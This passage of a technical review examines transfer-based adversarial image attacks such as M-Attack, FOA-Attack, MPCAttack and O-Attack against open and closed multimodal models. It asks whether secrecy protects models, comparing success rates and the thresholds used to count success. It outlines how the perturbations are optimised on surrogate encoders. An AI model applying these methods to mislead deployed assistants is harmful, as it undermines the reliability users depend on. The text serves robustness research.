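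M-Attack grew out of a study of attacks that had failed on commercial models. Their perturbations looked like uniform noise, and the models often gave vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". At each step, M-Attack takes a different random crop of the altered image, enlarges it and adjusts the perturbation to make the crop more like the target. Every large region must then resemble the target by itself, so the perturbation cannot rely on one exact position relative to the surrogate model's patches. Cropping seems to work rather like adding surrogates, because each crop gives a slightly different gradient and averaging keeps what they have in common. M-Attack also averages over three CLIP models with different patch sizes, because small patches favour fine detail and large ones favour overall structure.

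M-Attack matches only the vector that summarises the whole image. Many multimodal models pass the vectors of individual patches to the language model as well, and a perturbation can get the summary right and the patches wrong. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, therefore match both. Their FOA-Attack sorts the patch vectors of each image into a few clusters, which removes repetition, then pairs the altered image's clusters with the target's at the lowest total cost:

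minimise Σ C_ab π_ab

C_ab is 1 minus the cosine similarity between cluster a in the altered image and cluster b in the target, and π_ab is the amount of a that the method assigns to b. FOA-Attack also gives less weight to surrogates that prove easy to fool, because the perturbation might otherwise work very well on one encoder and poorly on the others.

All these surrogates are CLIP models, the one-family case in the table. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines encoders trained in three ways: CLIP, DINOv2, which is trained without captions, and the encoder of InternVL3-1B, a small but complete multimodal model. The paper's attack, MPCAttack, joins their vectors into one long vector, which it pulls towards the target image's and pushes away from the original's. Removing any of the three encoders made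 the attack weaker. DINOv2 was the worst of four single surrogates against LLaVA, so its contribution here suggests that a surrogate can help a group simply because its errors differ from the others'.

The same experiment suggests where the shared features come from. Removing CLIP weakened the attack most, and replacing CLIP with a newer version of SigLIP, which also learned from captions, weakened it too. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoders in multimodal models have a lot in common with encoders trained on captions. That could be because training on captions leads different developers to similar features, or because many developers start from CLIP or related models. A provider could avoid the second problem by training its own encoder, but the first would be much harder to avoid.

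Earlier attacks usually match the output of each surrogate's last layer, where CLIP compares images with text, so features specific to one encoder's final step can dominate the perturbation. O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, matches several late layers instead. It leaves out early layers because the correspondence between images and text has not yet formed there. It also switches off random parts of the surrogate at each step and penalises perturbations that work much better on some surrogates than on others.

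In October 2026, Jia and colleagues extended FOA-Attack to brighten, darken and tint the altered image during the computation, mimicking differences in exposure and white balance. An encoder should recognise a market both at noon and under yellow lamps, so a perturbation that still works after these changes is less likely to depend on one surrogate's response to exact colours. The new version also matches clusters less strictly. The older version had to match every cluster, even when the other image contained nothing similar, and a forced match could misdirect the perturbation.

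None of these improvements required new information about a victim model. When Nie and colleagues attacked GPT-5.4 using the same three CLIP models as surrogates, O-Attack succeeded more than twice as often as M-Attack. The provider's secrecy was the same in both tests, so M-Attack's lower rate reflected the limits of the method at least as much as any protection from hidden weights. A low success rate for today's best attack could also make secrecy look more protective than it is.

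### Do separately trained encoders represent images alike?

Success on a hidden model is indirect evidence of shared features. With open models, researchers can compare the vectors themselves. Nie and colleagues did this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold one model's vectors for n images, one row per image, and let Y hold another model's vectors for the same images, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

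CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula is easier to understand as a comparison of two tables. For each model, make a table of how similar every image is to every other, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the tables. It equals 1 when the models arrange the images identically, even if one set of vectors is a rotated copy of the other. Rotation makes no difference to a feature-alignment attack, although it matters for some image jailbreaks.

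The researchers used 1,000 captioned photographs to compare the last five layers of two CLIP surrogates with those of the encoders in two open victim models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Some earlier pairs of late layers in the larger CLIP model and InternVL were more similar than the final pair, which is why O-Attack uses several layers. The InternVL comparison is more informative because InternVL's developers trained their own encoder, whereas LLaVA's is a CLIP model.

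These scores may overstate how similar the models are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can be high even for unrelated models when there are many features per image and few images. In the simplest case, where each model has d independent and equally variable features and is tested on n images, unrelated models score about d/(n + d), or 0.5 for 1,000 features and 1,000 images. Real features are far from independent, which lowers the score, but Nie and colleagues use the plain CKA formula, which doesn't correct for this effect.

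Searching many pairs of layers for the highest score inflates the result further, since some pairs will score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling one model's images many times, which destroys any real correspondence. They then measure how far the original score exceeds the shuffled ones. A comparison of CLIP with InternVL would be more convincing after that correction.

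*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader argument for shared features. It proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". One of its arguments is that few ways of representing images work well for many tasks at once, so developers of more general models have fewer options.

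"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models by checking whether pairs of models picked the same nearest neighbours for each image. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled each other, while weaker models varied more. If the same holds for closed models, secrecy will protect them less as they improve, because the best private encoders will come to resemble the best public ones.

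Most criticism of the hypothesis concerns its stronger claim that vision models and language models are converging. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour test with many more images. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 captioned images, but 0.8% among 15 million. The two models had often agreed in the small collection only because it contained no closer matches.

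Gröger and colleagues found that after their correction, vision and language models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but the apparent convergence in how they arrange items overall largely disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also finds agreement on which items are related, but much less on how far apart they are. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that no linear mapping can align existing vision and language representations, and that larger models will not fix this because the mismatch lies in the data.

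These objections barely weaken the case against secrecy, because a transfer attack goes from one vision model to another. In the larger collections used by Koepke and colleagues, models of the same kind still agreed well, with nearest-neighbour scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Their examples include DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained in quite different ways.

A larger problem is that all these tests use unaltered images. They measure where two encoders place a photograph, whereas transfer depends on which way each encoder's output moves when the pixels change slightly. Two encoders can place photographs similarly but respond differently to those changes. DINOv2 and CLIP give images fairly similar neighbours, yet DINOv2 was a poor surrogate for LLaVA, which uses CLIP, and attacks on CLIP barely transferred even to FARE. Similar features probably make transfer more likely, but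 they predict its success rate poorly.

### Inferring what closed models share

Nobody outside the companies has measured how similar a closed model's features are to CLIP's. Computing CKA requires the model's internal vectors, and Demontis and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot directly measure gradient alignment with a black-box model. The evidence that closed models share these features is that transferred attacks work on them.

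Li and colleagues hypothesised that shared, transferable features exist when they introduced M-Attack in 2025. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the visual architectures of commercial models are not public, but argue from their attack's success rates that it captures cues that stay stable across models. Jia and colleagues describe the internal representations of closed models as "difficult to access or approximate", which is close to the argument for secrecy.

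It is reasonable to infer shared features from an attack's success, but there are other possible explanations. The closed model may contain an encoder derived from CLIP, in which case the attack's success is weak evidence about how separately trained encoders behave. The perturbation may also contain a faint picture of the target. M-Attack deliberately builds recognisable detail into the image, and Li and colleagues report that MPCAttack's perturbations capture the target's characteristics better than earlier ones. A sensitive encoder might then be responding partly to detail that is really in the image. Secrecy would be little help against that either, but the weakness would be different from an error the models share.

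The attacks do not work equally well on all closed models. MPCAttack images usually steered GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 to the target, but seldom did so with Claude 3.5. Such a large gap would be surprising if all capable models had much the same features, although a filter or different preprocessing could also produce it.

A defender of secrecy can argue that the overlap may shrink. A provider that trains on images and text together from the start does not need to borrow an encoder, and its model can learn visual features from private data while learning to write answers. If attacks transfer today mostly because models use the same or related encoders, attacks computed on CLIP should become less effective against such models. But the change should matter much less if Huh and colleagues are right that models handling the same range of tasks converge on similar features.

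Outsiders cannot check how far Gemini's features differ from CLIP's, but they can test Google's open-weight Gemma 4, which comes both with and without a vision encoder. Researchers could compute attacks on CLIP and compare how well they work on the two versions. If the attacks failed on the version without an encoder, that would suggest that providers can escape CLIP-based attacks by building models differently. But attackers could then use Gemma 4 as a surrogate for other models without an encoder.

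## The same attacks tested on open and closed models

A success rate against GPT-5.4 is hard to interpret without a rate for the same attack on an open-weight model. Jia and colleagues published a closely matched comparison in 2026. They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target images and altered each photograph to resemble its target, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their surrogates were three CLIP models, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B. They asked six open-weight models and six closed models to describe every altered photograph in at most 25 words.

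Each victim model also described the target image, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the rating was at least 0.5, which roughly means the descriptions had the same main subject.

The open-weight models were two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of InternVL3, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and LLaVA-1.6. The closed models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives the average success rates of five attacks. M-Attack-V2 is a successor to M-Attack that steadies each step by averaging over several crops, and IAU-FOA is the 2026 version of FOA-Attack.

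| Attack | Six open-weight models | Six closed models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 59.2% | 34.8% | 24.4 |
| FOA-Attack | 63.4% | 39.7% | 23.7 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 74.7% | 53.7% | 21.0 |
| MPCAttack | 78.5% | 58.9% | 19.6 |
| IAU-FOA | 86.3% | 75.0% | 11.3 |

All five attacks worked better on the open models. Even so, the strongest one misled the closed models three times out of four.

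Jia and colleagues computed every perturbation on the five surrogates and treated all twelve victims as black boxes. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-VL-72B and calculate its gradients, but these attacks never used the open victims' weights. The attacker used about as little information about the open models as about the closed ones and still succeeded more often on the open ones, so most of the gap in the last column probably comes from differences between the models other than secrecy.

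Secrecy could still help indirectly, because researchers know which encoders open models use and can choose surrogates that resemble them. For example, the surrogate InternVL3-1B belongs to the same family as two of the open victim models. That overlap seems to have mattered little, since leaving out both InternVL victims lowers the open models' average under IAU-FOA by less than 1.5 points.

### Why the gap narrowed

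The gap in attack success rate between open and closed models fell by more than half from M-Attack to IAU-FOA. Part of this drop occurs because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the gap tends to shrink as both rates rise. The drop may therefore overstate how much better attacks weaken the protection of closed models.

Measured by failure rate, however, the closed models' relative advantage was slightly larger against IAU-FOA than against M-Attack. M-Attack failed 65.2% of the time on closed models and 40.8% on open ones, a ratio of 1.6. IAU-FOA failed 25.0% of the time on closed models and 13.7% on open ones, a ratio of 1.8.

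The odds ratio takes both successes and failures into account. If p_o is the success rate on open models and p_c the rate on closed models, then

odds ratio = [p_o / (1 − p_o)] / [p_c / (1 − p_c)]

The odds of success were 2.7 times as high on open models as on closed ones for M-Attack, and 2.1 times as high for IAU-FOA. At a ratio of 2.7, an attack that succeeded 86.3% of the time on open models would have succeeded about 70% of the time on closed ones, a gap of 16.5 points. By this estimate, the 100% ceiling on success rates accounts for about 8 of the 13 points by which the gap narrowed, and IAU-FOA's extra success on closed models accounts for the other 5.

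Some of those 5 points may come from tuning. Jia and colleagues chose three of IAU-FOA's settings by trying several values on the six closed models, with 100 image pairs, and keeping the values that worked best on average. They took the older attacks' method-specific settings from the original papers. The tuning probably helped IAU-FOA most on the closed models, and it gave the attacker some feedback that a pure transfer attack would not have.

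### Equal secrecy, unequal results

The averages hide large differences among the closed models:

| Closed model | M-Attack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 39.0% | 67.2% |

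The providers keep all six models about equally secret, so secrecy cannot explain why IAU-FOA and M-Attack succeeded more often on Claude Opus 4.8 than on GPT-5.4. The gap was 15 percentage points for IAU-FOA and 32 for M-Attack.

Claude Opus 4.8 was about as easy to mislead as some open models. IAU-FOA succeeded on it 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each of the five attacks succeeded more often on Opus 4.8 than on at least one open model. Jia and colleagues also tested AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image generator and does not keep to the 16/255 budget. It succeeded 32.4% of the time on Opus 4.8, more than on any other model in the comparison, but only 5.5% of the time on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

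A closed model's apparent resistance also depends on the attack. MPCAttack's success rate was about 15 to 17 points higher than M-Attack-V2's on the two Gemini models, but the two attacks were within one point of each other on the other four closed models. MPCAttack's success rate was 28 points lower on GPT-5.4 than on Gemini 3.5 Flash, while IAU-FOA's was only 10 points lower. A low success rate for a single attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is hard to mislead.

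Wang and colleagues found an even wider spread among one company's models. They tested their own attack, PRAF-Attack, on six open and six closed models at the same budget. It succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and 60.8% of the time on GPT-5.4. Both models are closed, yet the 32-point difference between them is far larger than the 12.6-point gap between the averages for open models (87.7%) and closed models (75.1%). GPT-4o was also easier to mislead than any of the open models, on which the attack succeeded 85.9% to 90.2% of the time.

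Open models can also be hard to mislead. Yuan and colleagues tested FRA-Attack, which weakens very fine pixel patterns in the surrogate's gradient, on six open and six closed models. Its lowest success rate was 28.0%, on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. Among the closed models, the lowest was 44.5%, on GPT-5.4.

The true effect on Gemma 3 may be even smaller. Four older attacks succeeded on 9% to 16% of images with Gemma 3, but on no more than 2% with any other model. This suggests that the judge sometimes rated Gemma 3's descriptions as similar even when the attack had done little. Gemma 3's weights are public, so its resistance can't come from secrecy.

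### Age, encoders and filters

In Jia and colleagues' comparison, the open models date from 2024 and 2025, and the closed ones from 2026. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 suggest that the age difference could matter a good deal. PRAF-Attack also succeeded more often on Gemini 2.5 (81.3%) than on Gemini 3.1 (70.2%). But it succeeded less often on Claude 4.6 (69.2%) than on Claude 4.7 (76.5%), so newer models are not always more resistant. Release date is only a rough proxy for changes in size, training and image processing.

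Yuan and colleagues tested newer open models, including Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.5. M-Attack averaged 34.7% on their six closed models, almost exactly the same as in Jia and colleagues' tests. On the open models it averaged only 44.9%, compared with 59.2% in Jia and colleagues' tests. The gap between open and closed models was therefore 10 points instead of 24, and for FRA-Attack it was 7 points. Newer open models may well be harder to attack, but Gemma 3 strongly affects these averages. Without it, the gap is about 15 points for M-Attack and 14 for FRA-Attack.

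The open models may also have more in common with the surrogates. LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP model, as are three of the five surrogates that Jia and colleagues used, and LLaVA-1.6 was the easiest of their twelve victims to mislead with M-Attack. Mismatched encoders can make an attack fail. *VEAttack* (2025) computed attacks on the encoders of two open models, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, and found that they mostly failed on other open models at 16/255. The paper suggests that encoders develop more specialised features as they become more complex and train on more data. If closed models have such encoders, attacks computed on CLIP could do worse on them.

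How a model combines images with text can also matter. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) repeated an earlier attack and found that targeted attacks transferred notably better between models with similar encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The paper also argues that attackers can control BLIP-2 and similar models more easily than LLaVA because BLIP-2 merges images and text differently, and it calls comparing targeted success rates directly across such different architectures "imprudent". If this is right, an average over six varied models depends heavily on which six it includes.

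Closed services may also process or filter images in ways that open models do not. Published resizing rules probably explain little of the gap, because Jia and colleagues used photographs of only 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than the images that OpenAI and Anthropic shrink. Content filters were also unlikely to intervene, since the photographs and targets show mostly everyday scenes.

A provider could still compress or smooth images without disclosing it. Jia and colleagues found that such simple filters lower their attack's success rate, so an undisclosed filter could explain part of the gap. Keeping the filter secret may not add any protection, though, because these attacks do not adapt to the model being attacked. An open model with the same filter might resist them just as well.

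### A fairer comparison of frontier models

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on a set of victims that are closer in age and ability. Several of their tests used six of the models they call commercial, two of which are open-weight. O-Attack's success rates at 16/255 were 83.2% on Qwen 3.5 and 79.7% on Kimi K2.5, the two open-weight models. The rates for the four closed models were 85.7% on Grok, 81.6% on Claude 4.6, 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 and 77.2% on GPT-5.4. The highest and lowest of the six rates were both on closed models.

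Two more of the commercial models, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5, are also open-weight, which allows a comparison of four closed models with four open ones. These are the averages for each group:

| Attack | Four closed models | Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | Those two plus GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 36.9% | 45.2% | 43.4% |
| FOA-Attack | 45.9% | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 67.3% | 72.9% | 72.1% |
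| MPCAttack | 66.0% | 77.0% | 72.3% |
| O-Attack | 81.4% | 81.5% | 77.5% |

Under O-Attack, the closed models did no better than Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, and slightly worse than the group of four open models. The other attacks succeeded less often on the closed models, but the differences are much smaller than in Jia and colleagues' comparison. The largest difference, 11 points under MPCAttack, comes mostly from GPT-5.4. The attack's average success rate on the other three closed models is 73.5%, which leaves a gap of about 3 points.

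Nie and colleagues found a similar result when they asked the same six models questions about photographs altered with O-Attack. Average accuracy fell from 56.9% to 16.4% on the four closed models, and from 68.2% to 15.4% on the two open ones. The closed models kept 29% of their original accuracy and the open models 23%.

All eight models in the table received the images through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The open models therefore ran on someone else's servers, as the closed ones did, and those servers may have applied their own image processing. Researchers usually run open models on their own machines, so this setup removes one difference between the open and closed models.

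The model names are imprecise. According to the paper's list of versions, "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and "Claude 4.6" is Sonnet rather than the larger Opus. The main results refer to "Grok 4.3", but the list gives Grok 4.1 Fast, so it is unclear which version the researchers tested. The Qwen model, by contrast, is very large, with 397 billion parameters. The table therefore does not compare each company's best model. It is hard to guess which way this biases the result, since Jia and colleagues found Opus 4.8 easier to mislead than Sonnet 4.6.

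Two or four open models is also a small sample, and different research groups can get different rates for the same model. Nie and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both tested M-Attack with the same three CLIP surrogates and the same budget. Nie and colleagues reported rates of 49.5% for Kimi K2.5 and 52.2% for GLM-4.6V, while Yuan and colleagues reported 39.4% and 62.2%. Because the two groups' results differ by about 10 points on each model, in opposite directions, gaps of a few points between open and closed models mean little.

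The result also depends on which closed models are included. Nie and colleagues tested two other models that their developers offer as services, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite. O-Attack succeeded 73.1% of the time on Nova and 49.2% on Seed, the lowest rate among the paper's 24 models. Adding both would lower the closed average to 74.6%, about 3 points below the average for the four open models. Seed's responses sometimes indicated that something was wrong with the images. In one example it described a "distorted, glitched image" of canal boats, where most models described only boats in a marina.

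The choice of open models matters just as much. Nie and colleagues ran seven smaller open models on their own machines, including LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. M-Attack averaged 55.4% on these seven, and O-Attack averaged 87.0%. The four closed models seem to have an advantage over this group of 18 points under M-Attack and 6 under O-Attack. Their advantage over Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 is 8 points under M-Attack and disappears under O-Attack. Closed models can therefore look better protected when compared mainly with small or old open models than when compared with their open competitors.

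### An experiment that would isolate secrecy

A direct test would keep the victim model the same and change only what the attackers know about it. Several teams would attack one model without being told its name. The organisers would randomly give each team a different amount of information, but the same photographs, targets, budget, computing time and scoring rule. No team could query the model while preparing its images. The levels of information might look like this:

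| What a team receives | What it can do with it |
|---|---|
| Only the fact that the model accepts images | Guess which surrogates to use |
| The rules for resizing images | Prepare the perturbation for those rules |
| The name of the vision encoder | Choose the same encoder, or a related one |
| The encoder's weights | Calculate the encoder's exact gradients |
| All the weights | Calculate gradients through the whole model |

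Let A(K) be the average success rate of teams that have information K. The protection from hiding one more item, c, is

A(K with c) − A(K)

and the protection from complete secrecy is A(everything) − A(nothing). Age, architecture, filters and image processing would be the same throughout, so they could not explain the difference. The organisers would need several teams at each level, because one unusually skilled team could otherwise distort the result. The matched comparisons described above come close to measuring A(nothing) for many different models, but they do not measure A(K) for better-informed attackers on the same models.

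The value of each item would depend on the others. If the developer used a public encoder without training it further, the encoder's name is nearly as useful as its weights, because the team can download them. The name of a private encoder may be almost useless. It would therefore make sense to run the experiment twice, once on a model with a public encoder and once on one with a private encoder. A provider could also run it on its own closed model by giving selected information to outside teams under a confidentiality agreement.

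Demontis and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the learned weights. For multimodal models, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses "gray-box" for attackers who know some parts, such as the vision encoder, but not the full language model. The survey describes this case as particularly relevant because developers often combine open-source parts with proprietary ones.

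The nearest experiment used simple image classifiers. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of images from Google and another from Bing. They trained three architectures with four different balances between the two classes. The surrogate and victim could match or differ in data source, architecture and class balance, which gave eight combinations.

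This design separates causes that the comparisons of multimodal models mix together. If the surrogate and victim differ only in architecture, any drop in the attack's success comes from that difference. The researchers ran about 13,000 tests with 14 attacks and found that mismatches in data source, architecture and class balance all noticeably weakened the attacks. They became interested in the problem while trying to test large companies' commercial models, when they realised they did not know what data or architecture to use for a surrogate.

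However, Alecci and colleagues varied how well the surrogate matched the victim, not what the attacker knew. They note that real attackers don't know which of the eight combinations they face. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim may still match it by chance, or because both sides chose the same popular architecture. The drop in attack success from a definite mismatch therefore probably overstates the protection from secrecy. Alecci and colleagues also describe an earlier framework, FAIL, in which Suciu and colleagues more directly varied what the attacker knew, including the victim's features, architecture and training examples.

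*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) offers a way to test the effect of hidden training data on its own. The researchers gave the surrogate and victim the same architecture and varied how many training images they shared. Each model trained on half of the available images, for instance 30,000 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in a standard collection, so the two sets could overlap completely, partly or not at all. The same approach would work for vision encoders, although training many of them would take far more compute.

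*PA-Attack* (2026) attacked open multimodal models using only the weights of their vision encoders. With a small perturbation budget of 2/255, its untargeted attack reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by an average of 77.1% across several tasks, and those of a version of OpenFlamingo by 63.4%. An attacker who has the exact encoder can evidently do a lot of damage without the rest of the model. But the rival attacks in the main comparison also had access to the encoder, so the study does not measure how much worse an attacker without it would have done.

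What an attacker knows about a model may affect the result for a single image differently from the average result across many images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested whether attackers with different levels of knowledge about a classifier could predict which adversarial examples would transfer to it. Small changes to the classifier's training or data made the outcome unpredictable. The paper concluded that attackers could not reliably predict the result for a particular image without the classifier's internal parameters, and that transfer was therefore "not much of a threat" to real systems.

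That conclusion is hard to defend for current multimodal models. An attacker whose images mislead Claude Opus 4.8 82% of the time does not need to know which ones will fail, especially if failures have no consequences. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who has only one chance or who risks detection with every failed image. The experiment with differently informed teams could also measure this if the organisers asked each team to predict which of its images would succeed.

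## How far success rates from 2023 to 2026 can be compared

Published success rates on closed models rose from 22% in 2023 to 95% in 2025. In 2026, the attack that had reached 95% succeeded less than 30% of the time on a newer GPT model. Some of this variation comes from real differences between attacks and models, but much of it comes from changes in how researchers count a success.

### From Bard to GPT-4.5

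The transfer test for multimodal models dates from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which attacked only open models, using a method that later papers call AttackVLM. In the same year, Dong and colleagues tested a commercial chatbot, Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the success rate of Dong and colleagues' attack on image descriptions as 22%, and Li and colleagues add that Bard rejected 5% of the images.

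M-Attack followed in March 2025. With 100 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, it succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and 94% on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The paper's title gives a rate of over 90%, but that applies only to OpenAI's models. The rate was 78% on Gemini 2.0, 37% on Claude 3.7 and 29% on Claude 3.5.

Li and colleagues also reran Dong and colleagues' attack, which succeeded only 4% of the time on Gemini 2.0. This low rate does not establish that Google's model has become far more resistant since Bard, because the two studies defined success differently. Dong and colleagues counted wrong descriptions, while Li and colleagues required the description to resemble a chosen target image. In 75% of the failed attempts on Gemini 2.0, the model still gave a vague answer, so the attack seems to have disrupted roughly 70% of all descriptions without steering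 them to the target.

### How a description becomes a success

The main papers since M-Attack measure success with the same basic procedure as Jia and colleagues' comparison of open and closed models. A judge model rates how similar the victim model's descriptions of the altered and target images are, and the attack counts as successful if the rating passes a threshold.

Li and colleagues wrote instructions for the judge that Nie and colleagues later reused almost word for word. The judge should ignore differences in wording and small details. A score from 0.5 to 0.7 means that the descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. A score from 0.3 to 0.5 means that they have only a general theme in common. A score of exactly 0.5 fits both bands, so it matters whether a paper counts it:

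| Paper | Score needed | Image pairs in main test | Surrogates used for M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | above 0.3 | 100 | three CLIP models |
| Jia and colleagues, 2025 | above 0.5 | 1,000 | three CLIP models |
| Jia and colleagues, 2026 | at least 0.5 | 1,000 | three CLIP models, DINOv2, InternVL3-1B |
| Nie and colleagues, 2026 | above 0.5 | 1,000 | three CLIP models |

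The prompts differ too. In 2025, Jia and colleagues asked models to "Describe this image", and in 2026 they added a 25-word limit. A shorter description leaves less room for conflicting details, but it may omit the part that matches.

The threshold can decide whether an attack counts as a success. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat so that models would report sheep in a grassy field. Gemma 3 described a train decorated with portraits of sheep. If the judge scored this 0.4 for a related theme, the attack would succeed under Li and colleagues' rule and fail under the other three. Gemini 3.1 described sheep in the back of a red Yamaha utility vehicle, which is the right subject in the wrong place. If the judge scored this exactly 0.5, the attack would succeed under Jia and colleagues' 2026 rule but fail under Nie and colleagues' rule and Jia and colleagues' 2025 rule.

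Li and colleagues also labelled each target image by hand with keywords such as "kid, eating, cake", and asked GPT-4o to look for them in the victim's description, accepting close synonyms. They reported how often the description matched at least one keyword, more than half, or all. If the keywords for the sheep picture were "sheep", "grass" and "field", the decorated train would pass the first test and fail the other two.

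On GPT-4o, M-Attack passed these three tests on 82%, 54% and 13% of 100 images. Its 95% success rate came from the same images, so at least 13 of the 95 successes matched no keyword. Only about one image in eight produced a description that included everything the researchers considered important in the target.

The judge seldom scores unrelated descriptions as high as 0.5. In Jia and colleagues' 2026 tests, an attack called COA averaged a 0.1% success rate on six closed models. If the judge often gave unrelated descriptions that score, even an attack that did almost nothing would have had a higher rate.

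### What the 95% becomes under a stricter test

Li and colleagues repeated their test with 1,000 images and several thresholds:

| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 86.8% with the larger sample, then to 61.4% with the threshold also raised to 0.5, although the attack and the model did not change.

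The success rates were the same at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, and the same at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge apparently used only a few distinct scores. The success rate can therefore depend heavily on whether a score equal to the threshold counts as a success. On GPT-4o, 21.5% of the images passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6. If they all scored exactly 0.5, the success rate would be 39.9% under a rule of "above 0.5" and 61.4% under "at least 0.5". Li and colleagues say that a successful score "exceeds" the threshold. If they applied this literally, these images scored above 0.5 and both rules give 61.4%.

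In 2025, Jia and colleagues retested M-Attack with 1,000 images and a threshold of 0.5. They found success rates of 60.3% on GPT-4o, 44.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.0% on Claude 3.5, all within about a percentage point of Li and colleagues' results. Two groups can therefore get nearly the same success rates when they use the same surrogates, models and threshold.

Tests on 100 images tend to give higher success rates than tests on 1,000. Jia and colleagues' 2025 paper reports 73% for M-Attack on GPT-4o with 100 images, 13 points more than with 1,000. In their 2026 paper, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on six closed models with 100 image pairs and 75.0% with 1,000. The 100 pairs were probably easier, because M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, which the researchers had not tuned on those pairs, also scored 10 points higher on them. Tuning IAU-FOA on the smaller sample would not explain those two methods' gains.

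### Newer models did not all become harder to mislead

The 2025 and 2026 retests all used a threshold of 0.5 and 1,000 image pairs, so M-Attack's success rates can be compared across model generations. Where the last column gives two rates, the first comes from Jia and colleagues and the second from Nie and colleagues.

| Provider | Models tested in 2025 | Models tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 60.3%, GPT-4.1 60.8% | GPT-5.4 21.9% and 29.1%, GPT-5.5 28.5% |
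| Google | Gemini 2.0 44.8% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 31.2% and 38.2%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 30.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 6.0%, Claude 3.7 8.9% | Sonnet 4.6 42.5% and 42.8%, Opus 4.8 53.5% |

M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell from the original 95% to between 21.9% and 29.1% on GPT-5.4. About 34 points of that drop come from the larger sample and stricter threshold. The other 32 to 40 points come from the newer model and any remaining differences between the tests.

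M-Attack became less successful on GPT and, to a lesser extent, on Gemini, but more successful on Claude. It rarely worked on Claude 3.5 or 3.7, but succeeded on about half of the images with Opus 4.8. Its average success rate across all the closed models in each of Jia and colleagues' papers barely changed, from 36.2% in 2025 to 34.8% in 2026.

Open-weight models offer a check on these trends, because their weights stay the same between tests. If an attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.6 changes, the cause must lie in the attack or the test:

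| Attack on LLaVA-1.6 | Jia and colleagues, 2025 | Jia and colleagues, 2026 | Nie and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 67.1% | 68.0% | 73.9% |
| FOA-Attack | 78.9% | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| AnyAttack | 38.4% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 1.6% | 30.9% | not tested |

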